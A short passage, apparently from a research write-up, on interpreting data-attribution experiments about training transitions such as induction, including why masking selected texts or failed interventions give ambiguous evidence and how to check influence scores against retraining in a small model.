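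A method can fail this efficiency test and still correctly explain a transition. For example, masking the repetitive texts it selects might delay induction in every seed, even though a simple search for repeated strings finds equally good texts with far less compute. Conversely, a data selection method can speed up training even if the explanation for why it works is wrong.

A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because the proposed kind of text may have no effect or the influence scores may have selected the wrong examples of it. Matlin and colleagues suggest checking the scores against retraining in a small model before rejecting the hypothesis. If the scores predict the effects of retraining well there, but intervening on the chosen texts still doesn't change the transition, the hypothesis is probably wrong. If the scores predict those effects badly, the failed intervention is only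 weak evidence against the hypothesis.
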